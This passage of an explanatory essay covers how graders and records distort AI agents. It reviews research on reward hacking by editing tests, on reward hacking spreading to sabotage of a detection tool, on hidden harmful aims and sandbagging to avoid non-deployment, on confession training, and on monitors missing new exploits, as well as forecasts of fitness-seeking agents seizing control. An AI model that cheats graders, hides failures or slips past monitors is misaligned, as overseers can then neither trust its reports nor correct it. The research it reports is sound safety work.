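The late copy mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded. A model acting purely from habit would have broken its promise about equally often in both columns, and one loyal to OpenAI's leadership would have broken it less often in the first. The late copy's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so the big change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a safety report, showed the same pattern.

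Learning to cheat also made models more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks where they learned to pass by editing the tests. On simple tasks involving compact expressions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2. The fictional documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit tests.

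The trend in o3 might instead reflect better recall of the fictional preferences, since the late copy mentioned them in its reasoning more often than the early one. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model correctly recalled a preference, and the overall trend remained. But on each of the ten tests they had added to their original four, this left at most 1.1% of the early copy's answers, so the check is weak.

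The method has other limits:

- It covers one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The copies had no safety training, so the rates don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released.
- It measures a model after further training on false documents, and that training may have changed more than its beliefs about preferences.
- A gap of zero could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't absorb or recall the documents. A more capable model might also notice that someone had altered its beliefs.
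- It doesn't show why a model follows the grader. A model might value approval for itself, or seek it to avoid being modified or to stay in use.

Documents in which owners retire the highest-scoring models might help with the last problem, because an agent that wanted to stay in use should then start scoring worse.

### How cheating spread to other misconduct

Training a model to cheat can affect more than its attitude to graders. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic training tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to end a program early with a signal that the testing software would count as success.

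The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned privately in about half of its answers about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly reply. It also cooperated with fictional criminals. Later safety training based on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

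A better explanation for this than habit or reward-seeking is that the model learned something broader about how it behaves. It had repeatedly done what its developers would forbid, and it extended that pattern to other situations. A reward-seeker might sabotage a cheating detector to protect its future scores, but it would have no obvious reason to help criminals. The rates don't apply to ordinary models, because the researchers taught this one how to cheat and chose tasks on which cheating would work.

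An experiment that changed the instructions supports this explanation. The researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. It still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. The grader rewarded the same tricks with and without this permission. But a model that cheats with permission is following its instructions, so training is less likely to teach it that it is the kind of model that breaks them.

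Later research found that this remedy can hide misconduct instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code while its instructions described it as a malicious, evil assistant. An earlier study had found that such instructions reduce the spread of misconduct in standard tests. But the new models still misbehaved under several other sets of instructions, while the original GPT-4.1 and a version trained to write secure code did not. The inoculation had partly tied the misconduct to cues in the instructions.

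*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a variant with a similar weakness. The researchers taught a model an invented word for a kind of quarantine and used it in the instructions that accompanied bad training examples. Bad behaviour often returned when later instructions contained an English synonym for the word, or even when they stated that the model was not in quarantine. How strongly it returned varied widely between training runs.

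*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes using the inoculating instruction only with examples that show the unwanted behaviour. The other examples come with neutral or unrelated instructions, or with ones that contradict it. In one test, the researchers wanted a model to learn to write in French but not in capital letters, so only the training examples written in capitals came with an instruction to use them. This is meant to make the model associate the unwanted behaviour with that specific instruction and not with anything similar.

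### The forecast about fitness-seeking

Redwood Research expects fitness-seeking to become a serious danger as AI systems improve, though it calls its analysis inherently speculative. It notes that current models already cheat on tests and play down problems to score well. It considers this behaviour somewhat incoherent but thinks it increasingly resembles a consistent motive. Such a motive could do well across many kinds of training because it is simple and works on almost any task. Redwood Research also assumes that developers will hand more and more of their own research to AI systems, including work that nobody can easily check.

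The first of the forecast's four parts is poor work that looks good, which Redwood Research calls "Potemkin work". A fitness-seeking agent tries to do well only in ways that somebody might check. Potemkin work would damage AI safety research more than research on making AI more capable, because developers can usually test whether a model has become more capable. They might then build much more powerful systems while relying on safety research that only looked sound.

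The second part is instability. One copy of an agent might adopt an ambitious goal during a long project, perhaps after covering up one mistake forces it to cover up more. It could pass the goal to other copies through shared memory or messages. Copies that care only about their current score would have little reason to defend their own aims, so the ambitious goal might spread.

Third, an outsider, such as a criminal or another AI system, could manipulate an agent that wants only a high score by promising it one in return for help. Finally, a very capable agent might take control from people because that would be the surest way to secure its score or its continued use.

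Redwood Research also explains why fitness-seekers might be safer than an AI system with a long-term plan to take power. Developers could satisfy many of them with few resources. Copies that care only about their own scores have little reason to protect each other, and one might report another for a reward. An agent that cares only about its present task also can't wait years for a good opportunity, so people would probably notice its misconduct early. These advantages are weakest for an agent that wants to stay in use, because it has a reason to hide anything that might lead developers to withdraw or retrain it.

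Redwood Research is partly sceptical of the most extreme part of the forecast, that wanting a high score on one task would lead an agent to take over the world. It isn't sure that systems powerful enough to do so would still be fitness-seekers. It also recognises other causes of poor work that looks good. A model may never have had useful feedback on tasks that are hard to check, or it may not be trying very hard.

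The evidence from o3 supports the first step of the argument, since the model became more sensitive to its grader during training. It is much less informative about the later steps. None of the experiments above shows a score-seeking motive turning into an ambitious goal and spreading between copies.

Some of the forecast is testable. Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers to adapt quickly to a new reward, because they only need to learn what now scores well. Researchers could truthfully tell an agent that a thorough check will determine its score, and make sure it believes them. If the agent could do the work properly but still oversold its results, habit would be a better explanation than fitness-seeking. If more practice on hard-to-check work removed the problem without making the agent less sensitive to its grader, the cause was probably a lack of skill. The forecast would also look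 weaker if larger training runs stopped increasing models' preference for the grader.

Researchers could test the prediction about instability by giving a harmful goal to a few copies of an agent in a large simulated project and seeing whether the others adopt it. Redwood Research proposes a similar exercise where testers control only a small share of the agents' actions and try to cause a failure elsewhere. If the goal repeatedly failed to spread even when the copies shared memory and worked together for a long time, this part of the forecast would be less plausible.

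A fall in visible cheating could mean that developers had removed the motive to cheat, but Redwood Research warns that training against the misconduct people notice can also favour agents that hide it better.

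## Ways to design records that distort less

An owner can improve a record without knowing whether an agent acts from habit or wants a high score, because both kinds of agent cheat less when cheating scores worse. However, most improvements create a new way to look good.

### Adjusting for difficulty

A plain win rate punishes an agent for taking hard cases. Difficulty adjustment compares each result with what a typical agent would have achieved in the same case. If $\hat p_i$ is the estimated chance of winning case $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the agent's score is its wins minus its expected wins:

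$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat p_i).$$

Winning a case with a 30% chance adds 0.7, while losing it subtracts only 0.3.

If the estimates for the legal agent's ten cases are correct, it expects 2.7 wins against a benchmark of 2.7 when it takes the strongest three, and 6.0 wins against a benchmark of 6.0 when it takes the first nine. Its expected score is zero either way, so hard cases no longer lower its score, but it still has no reason to take the other six, which are worth 180 to the client.

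An agent with unusual skills may even prefer cases that are worse for the client. Suppose typical agents win a certain case 10% of the time and this agent wins it 20% of the time. Taking the case adds 0.1 to the agent's expected score but loses the client 5. A case that every agent wins 95% of the time adds nothing to the score, although it is worth 70 to the client.

The owner can fix this by giving the agent 100 points for each win and subtracting 25 for each case it takes. The agent's expected score then equals the client's expected gain, so it does best by taking the nine cases worth taking. This is the same rule as the abstention threshold, with larger numbers. If settlement money also counts as points, the rule corrects the agent's advice on settlements too. An early offer of 20 is worth less than the 35 the agent expects from a trial, and an offer of 50 is worth more.

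This only works if the owner uses the total score. The average score per case is 70 for an agent that takes only the strongest case and about 42 for one that takes nine, so using the average would bring back the incentive to refuse weaker cases. But totals favour agents that receive more cases or better ones. The owner also has to assign a value to every outcome, which is easy for an unpaid debt and hard for a custody dispute.

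Adjusting for difficulty still helps compare agents that handled different cases, but the estimates can't come from the agent being scored. If it describes a case with an 80% chance of success as a 40% case, it gains 0.4 on average by taking it. Past results or a separate model could supply the estimates, but an agent that has read the whole file may still know more, as the surgeons did. Suppose the outside estimate is 60% for two cases whose true chances are 80% and 40%. An agent that takes only the first would score 0.2 on average, while one that takes both would average zero.

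A fair test of the adjusted score also needs outside estimates of each case's chance of success. If the agent refuses fewer cases after the owner introduces the score, someone still has to judge whether the remaining refusals are sensible. An agent that supplied its own estimates could justify any refusal by calling the case hopeless.

Luck also limits what the owner can learn. With the mix of ten cases above, an agent that wins 5 percentage points more often than expected needs about 280 cases before its lead is twice the typical variation due to luck.

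### Assigning cases and counting refusals

The owner can instead stop the agent from choosing its cases. If somebody assigns them at random from a common pool, no agent can raise its win rate by refusing hard ones, and over many cases the differences in win rate will mostly reflect skill.

The drawback is that nobody uses the agent's judgement about which cases to bring. With the ten cases, the client loses only 5 as a result, but the loss would be much larger in a pool with many hopeless claims. An agent can also neglect a bad assignment or advise the client to settle. And it needs an acceptable way to hand back a case that nobody could win honestly, since an option to stop and flag a faulty task sharply reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3.

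If a record counts every case offered to an agent, the agent can still refuse cases, but the record will show its refusals. Dranove and colleagues used a similar method to expose the surgeons' selection of patients, following everyone admitted with a heart attack as well as those who had surgery. If each refusal counted as a loss, however, the agent would take even the worst case. The owner could instead list refusals separately and give a random sample of the refused cases to another agent.

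Suppose 100 clients each bring the same ten cases, and the owner gives one in ten of the cases an agent refuses to a second, equally skilled agent. If the first agent takes only three cases from each client, it refuses 700, and the second agent gets 70 of them and wins about 35. Clients break even at a 25% chance of winning, so a 50% success rate is strong evidence that the first agent refused too many cases. If the first agent takes nine cases from each client, it refuses 100, and the second agent wins about two of the ten it gets. This is below the break-even rate, though ten cases are too few to prove much.

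Retesting those ten bad cases loses the clients about 50 altogether, far less than the 18,000 that the cautious agent's clients lose. The second agent shouldn't know which of its cases are retests, because it might then assume they are weak and put less work into them.

### Rewarding admissions separately

Choosing better cases to count doesn't help if the agent lies about what happened in them. As before, an agent gains by concealing a failure when $dK<F$. Warrants work by raising $K$, the penalty for a discovered lie. OpenAI has tried to reduce $F$, the penalty for admitting a failure, to zero.

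OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a second report after its main answer. This "confession" lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, one grader scored the main answer. Another scored only the confession, for completeness and accuracy, and that score never affected the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test could therefore keep the reward for passing and earn another by admitting what it had done.

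OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so readers can't tell from it how often the model confessed after breaking its instructions. The figure would be 4.4% if the model broke its instructions in 44% of cases and failed to confess in a tenth of those, but also if it broke them in 8.8% of cases and failed to confess in half.

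A second experiment used a weak grader for both the main answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, but the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of some other length, and the grader rated its main answers as more accurate while they became less accurate. The confessions meanwhile improved until the model admitted nearly every failure. The confession grader was just as easy to fool, so good grading can't explain the improvement.

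Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, suggest that honest confessions can score better than lies because a convincing one is easier to produce. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, it will score better by cheating. Lying in the confession might also work 50% of the time, but the model can instead point to the exact line where it cheated. If this convinces the grader more than half the time, confessing scores better than lying.

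The argument holds only if the model knows what it did wrong. Consistent with this, almost all of the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed. That is reassuring about the model's honesty, but it also means the tests contained few deliberate lies, so they are weak evidence about how confession training would affect a model that was trying to hide something.

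The follow-up by Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the main change was that it more often admitted breaking an instruction instead of saying it wasn't sure. The training may have made the model more thorough without making it more honest.

Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. It usually admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues treat most of these cases as borderline, which is fair if the aim is to count wrong answers. But an owner who wants to know whether the agent is protecting its own future would care most about the missing reason.

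Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to report on themselves and tested them in a setting where the untrained model did lie. Questioning detected hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98 in the trained models and 0 in the untrained model. A score of 1 means no missed objectives and no false alarms, and 0 means no objectives were detected. The trained models also gave between 28% and 100% of the details of those objectives. This is better evidence that training can reduce lying, although a hidden objective planted by researchers may be easier to report than a habit that developed during ordinary training.

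### Asking for a confession without training

An easier option is to add a form to the agent's report with a space for unresolved problems. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) tested this on GPT-5.6 Sol with 100 invented logs of an agent's work. In each log, the agent had made a narrow database query that succeeded and a broader one that never returned a result. A user then asked a question that only the broader query could answer.

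The model filled in the form alongside its answer. In 71 of the 100 cases it stated that nothing remained open, and in a second run it did so in 70. An AI judge found that the form disclosed the missing result in 30 cases of the second run, but the ordinary answer had already mentioned it in all 30.

In a separate check, Rocchia asked the model directly whether any query had left data missing, and it said yes for all 110 logs he tried, so ignorance doesn't explain why it left the problem out. The specific question got the model to report the gap, which a general space for problems had not done. Adding the sentence "Be honest in your response" to the logs, with no form, cut the number of answers that omitted the problem from 73 to 9. Most of the answers that did mention it still relied on the old data and gave the gap only as a caveat.

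The experiment tested one model on one kind of failure, and the model was reporting on work it hadn't done. Even so, it suggests that owners should ask about particular failures, such as missed deadlines or unread files. Barak and colleagues recognise that trained confessions have a similar limit, because a model may answer the questions people ask without revealing problems they didn't think of.

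General questions about a model's character are even less useful. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between how models said they would behave in a given type of situation and how they actually behaved. The models also understated how often they would do harm.

An agent can also confess to things it hasn't done. In tests for *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B answered 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions by admitting to traits it hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations and promoting itself. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a detailed, sinister-sounding confession from a model with no planted fault. The paper's results for 14 models with planted faults varied greatly with the fault and the wording of the question. Owners who reward confessions without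 checking them may get more false ones.

Even if the training reward doesn't punish confession, developers can also easily end up punishing it after training. Suppose a developer compares two versions of an agent, one that confesses to 20 faults in 100 tasks and one that confesses to 5. The second version may have just as many faults but confess to fewer of them. A developer who chose it for its lower count would then be penalising honesty.

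### Limited immunity in aviation

Aviation keeps reports of mistakes separate from punishment. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report hazards and their own mistakes. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and the FAA's rules forbid it to use a report against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

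The FAA may still record a violation against somebody who files a report if it learns of the mistake in another way. But it waives the fine or licence suspension if the mistake was inadvertent and the person filed the report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

A pilot who reports a mistake therefore gives the FAA nothing to use against them, so $F$ in the inequality is close to zero. The report also reduces what the pilot would lose if the FAA found out anyway. The promise is easier to believe because NASA, which receives the reports and learns the pilot's name, doesn't issue the penalties. The owner of an AI agent could copy this by sending confessions to a separate team that corrects the harm but has no say in which agents to keep. If the legal agent admitted missing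 a deadline, for example, the team could ask the court to accept a late filing.

OpenAI's training goes further than the aviation system, because a model can earn the confession reward for admitting deliberate cheating as well as honest mistakes. That makes sense if the aim is to find out what happened, but it doesn't discourage cheating, because the model keeps the reward for its main answer.

Voluntary reports are also a poor measure of how often things go wrong, because an airline whose crews file many reports may have either more problems or a more open culture. An owner who ranked agents by how many mistakes they reported would face the same ambiguity and give them a reason to stop reporting.

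### Judging results or judging choices

An owner who tries to learn about an agent by watching more of what it does can make the agent behave worse. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an expert who has career concerns and acts on private information. The employer benefits from observing the consequences of the expert's actions, but being able to observe the actions themselves can lead the expert to ignore useful information and do what people expect of an able expert.

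Suppose the legal agent must choose between a conventional argument, which is right in 70% of cases, and an unusual one, which is right in the other 30%. Half of all agents are good and always recognise the right argument. The rest are poor and recognise it 60% of the time. An agent doesn't know which kind it is.

Good agents conclude that the unusual argument is right in 30% of cases. Poor agents do so in 46%, because they often misread ordinary cases. Observers who see only which argument an agent used will put the chance that it is good at 39% if it used the unusual argument and 56% if it used the conventional one. An agent that cares about its reputation will therefore use the conventional argument even when its own analysis favours the unusual one.

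If observers see only whether the agent won, and the right argument always wins, following its own analysis is better for the agent's reputation. When its analysis favours the unusual argument, that analysis is right 63% of the time. A win raises the agent's reputation to 0.625 and a loss lowers it to zero, because good agents never lose. Its expected reputation is therefore 0.39 if it follows its analysis and 0.23 if it doesn't.

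Agents win 80% of their cases on average when each follows its own analysis, but only 70% when all of them use the conventional argument. Observers who see only which argument each agent chose also stop learning which agents are good, because the agents all choose the same one.

Prat compared seeing only the consequences of an expert's action with seeing both the consequences and the action. In that setting, seeing the action causes harm only under certain conditions on what able and less able experts tend to notice. His result concerns people who care what others think of them, so applying it to an agent that reads its own ratings is an inference.

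A grader that judged AI agents only by their results would reward o3 for copying answers from a hidden file. The owner could use separate judges for results and conduct. One would score the results without knowing which legitimate strategy the agent had used, while the other would search the log for forbidden acts and ignore whether the strategy was conventional. Penalising a model for its visible reasoning also risks teaching it to hide its intent.

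To reduce excessive caution, Lukyanov and colleagues propose paying advisers after some failures, which leaves the choice visible and makes a loss less damaging. Neither remedy helps much if the owner retires an agent after one defeat.

### Rating several agents together

Owners often rank agents against each other or give the whole team one score. In *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, Yildirim (2026) asks which kind of rating makes people work hardest when their future wages depend on how talented they seem. He extends Holmström's model of talent, effort and luck to several colleagues, who tend to have similar talent, perhaps because the same firm selected and trained them.

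A colleague's good result suggests that the whole group is talented, which raises an employer's estimate of an employee's talent. It also makes the employee's own good result look less like a product of effort. Because of this second effect, employees have less incentive to work when everybody's results are published than when each employer sees only its own employee's rating.

When luck is independent for each employee, the best confidential rating depends on whether luck or talent varies more:

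- If luck varies more than talent, the rating should rise when colleagues do well. Yildirim calls this team-based.
- If talent varies more than luck, the rating should fall when colleagues do well. He calls this relative performance.

The adjustment in his formulas can be small. Suppose two employees' talents have a correlation of 0.5. If the variance of luck is twice that of talent, the best rating rises by 0.34 points for each point in the employee's own result and by 0.03 for each point in the colleague's. If the variance of luck is half that of talent, the figures are 0.67 and −0.06. In both cases, the best rating produces about 7% more effort than full disclosure, but less than 1% more than a rating that leaves out the colleague's results.

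If luck affects all employees together, as in a bad market, the best rating gives more weight to relative performance. If employees help each other, it gives more weight to the team's performance.

Yildirim also finds that confidential ratings produce at least as much effort as public ones. The employer therefore prefers confidential ratings. Employees prefer public ones, because under them they work no harder and earn the same wages on average. When ratings must be public and employees face similar costs of effort, the employer does best by publishing all the results.

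These conclusions rest on strong assumptions. The employer commits to a rating system in advance, employees know no more about their own talent than anyone else does, and the exact formulas require talent and luck to follow normal distributions. The employer's only goal is to maximize total effort. Employees in the model can't refuse hard tasks, exploit the grader or choose whom they work with, so a rating that is best in the model may still encourage all three behaviours.

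Yildirim gives an example of the last problem. The journalist Kurt Eichenwald reported in 2012 that, under Microsoft's old ranking system, the best developers avoided working with other top developers for fear of falling in the rankings. An AI agent that could choose its team might do the same if it knew its rank and cared about it.

The theory applies awkwardly to copies of the same AI model, because their abilities may be almost identical and they have no effort to withhold in the ordinary sense unless instructions or training make their work depend on their ratings. Confidential ratings are impractical in an open market, where every buyer can look up every seller, but more realistic inside a company whose agents serve separate clients. Hiding colleagues' results also differs from shortening an agent's own record, which didn't save the honest mechanic's market at any length that Sperisen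 studied.

### Graders that are harder to exploit

The most direct response to a shortcut is to close it. In Thaman's tests, such measures cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs without a significant loss of correct work. They have an advantage over inoculation prompting, which limits what a model learns from cheating but still lets cheating earn reward.

The 0.8% counts only the exploits that the detection rules recognised. Thaman describes his rates as lower bounds, because new exploits might not trigger the rules. He manually checked 50 runs that the rules had cleared and found no exploits. But if 5% of the cleared runs had contained an exploit, a sample of 50 would have contained none about 8% of the time. The check can't rule out a rate of undetected exploits several times higher than 0.8%.

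A larger sample helps only if the checker can recognise an exploit that nobody has described. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested this in a simulation where agents matched orders with delivery records. An agent's visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. The agent could raise this score by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking orders complete without doing the work.

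Two fixed rules detected these known tricks better than an AI monitor did. In a set of 60 episodes, the rules caught all 14 attempts and wrongly flagged one of 35 honest failures. The monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught nine of the 14 and also flagged one honest failure.

The researcher then scripted a trick that neither the rules nor the monitor's instructions mentioned. The agent padded its list with orders that nobody had asked for and completed them, much as a legal agent might raise its win rate with trivial claims. Gemini flagged none of 25 such episodes, even when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. It usually described the padding accurately but didn't treat it as manipulation.

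A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 when it had the full log, and none of 25 similar-looking honest episodes. But its explanations described things that hadn't happened, such as the agent removing required orders. When Kezendirane gave it more evidence, it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest episodes, so a monitor that flags the right episodes for the wrong reasons may fail when the evidence changes.

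A low exploit rate after hardening has at least two explanations. The agents may have stopped cheating, or they may have moved to tricks that the rules and monitors don't cover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

An owner can get better evidence by paying people to attack the grader and rechecking a random sample of passes with methods the agent has never encountered. If 2% of passes depended on an unknown trick, a random sample of about 150 passes would have a 95% chance of including at least one that did. Both checks become outdated when a more capable model arrives, because it may find tricks that earlier models and testers missed.

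| Distortion | Remedy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing hard cases | Score total value minus costs | Needs a price for every outcome and favours agents that receive better cases |
| Refusing hard cases | Assign cases, or retest a sample of refusals | The agent may neglect cases it didn't want |
| Gaining a good score from easy cases | Score wins minus expected wins | Needs outside estimates and gives no reason to take hard cases |
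| Avoiding visible failure | Judge legitimate choices by their results, or pay for some failures | Results alone can reward shortcuts, and payment can excuse carelessness |
| Exploiting the grader | Close known loopholes and let the agent flag faulty tasks | Unknown loopholes remain |
| Hiding failures | Reward confessions separately and limit punishment | Misses faults the agent doesn't recognise and may invite false confessions |
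| Lying to buyers | Require a warrant | The buyer must be able to prove the lie |
| Avoiding strong colleagues | Keep colleagues' results out of an agent's rating | Removes a useful comparison when luck affects everyone |
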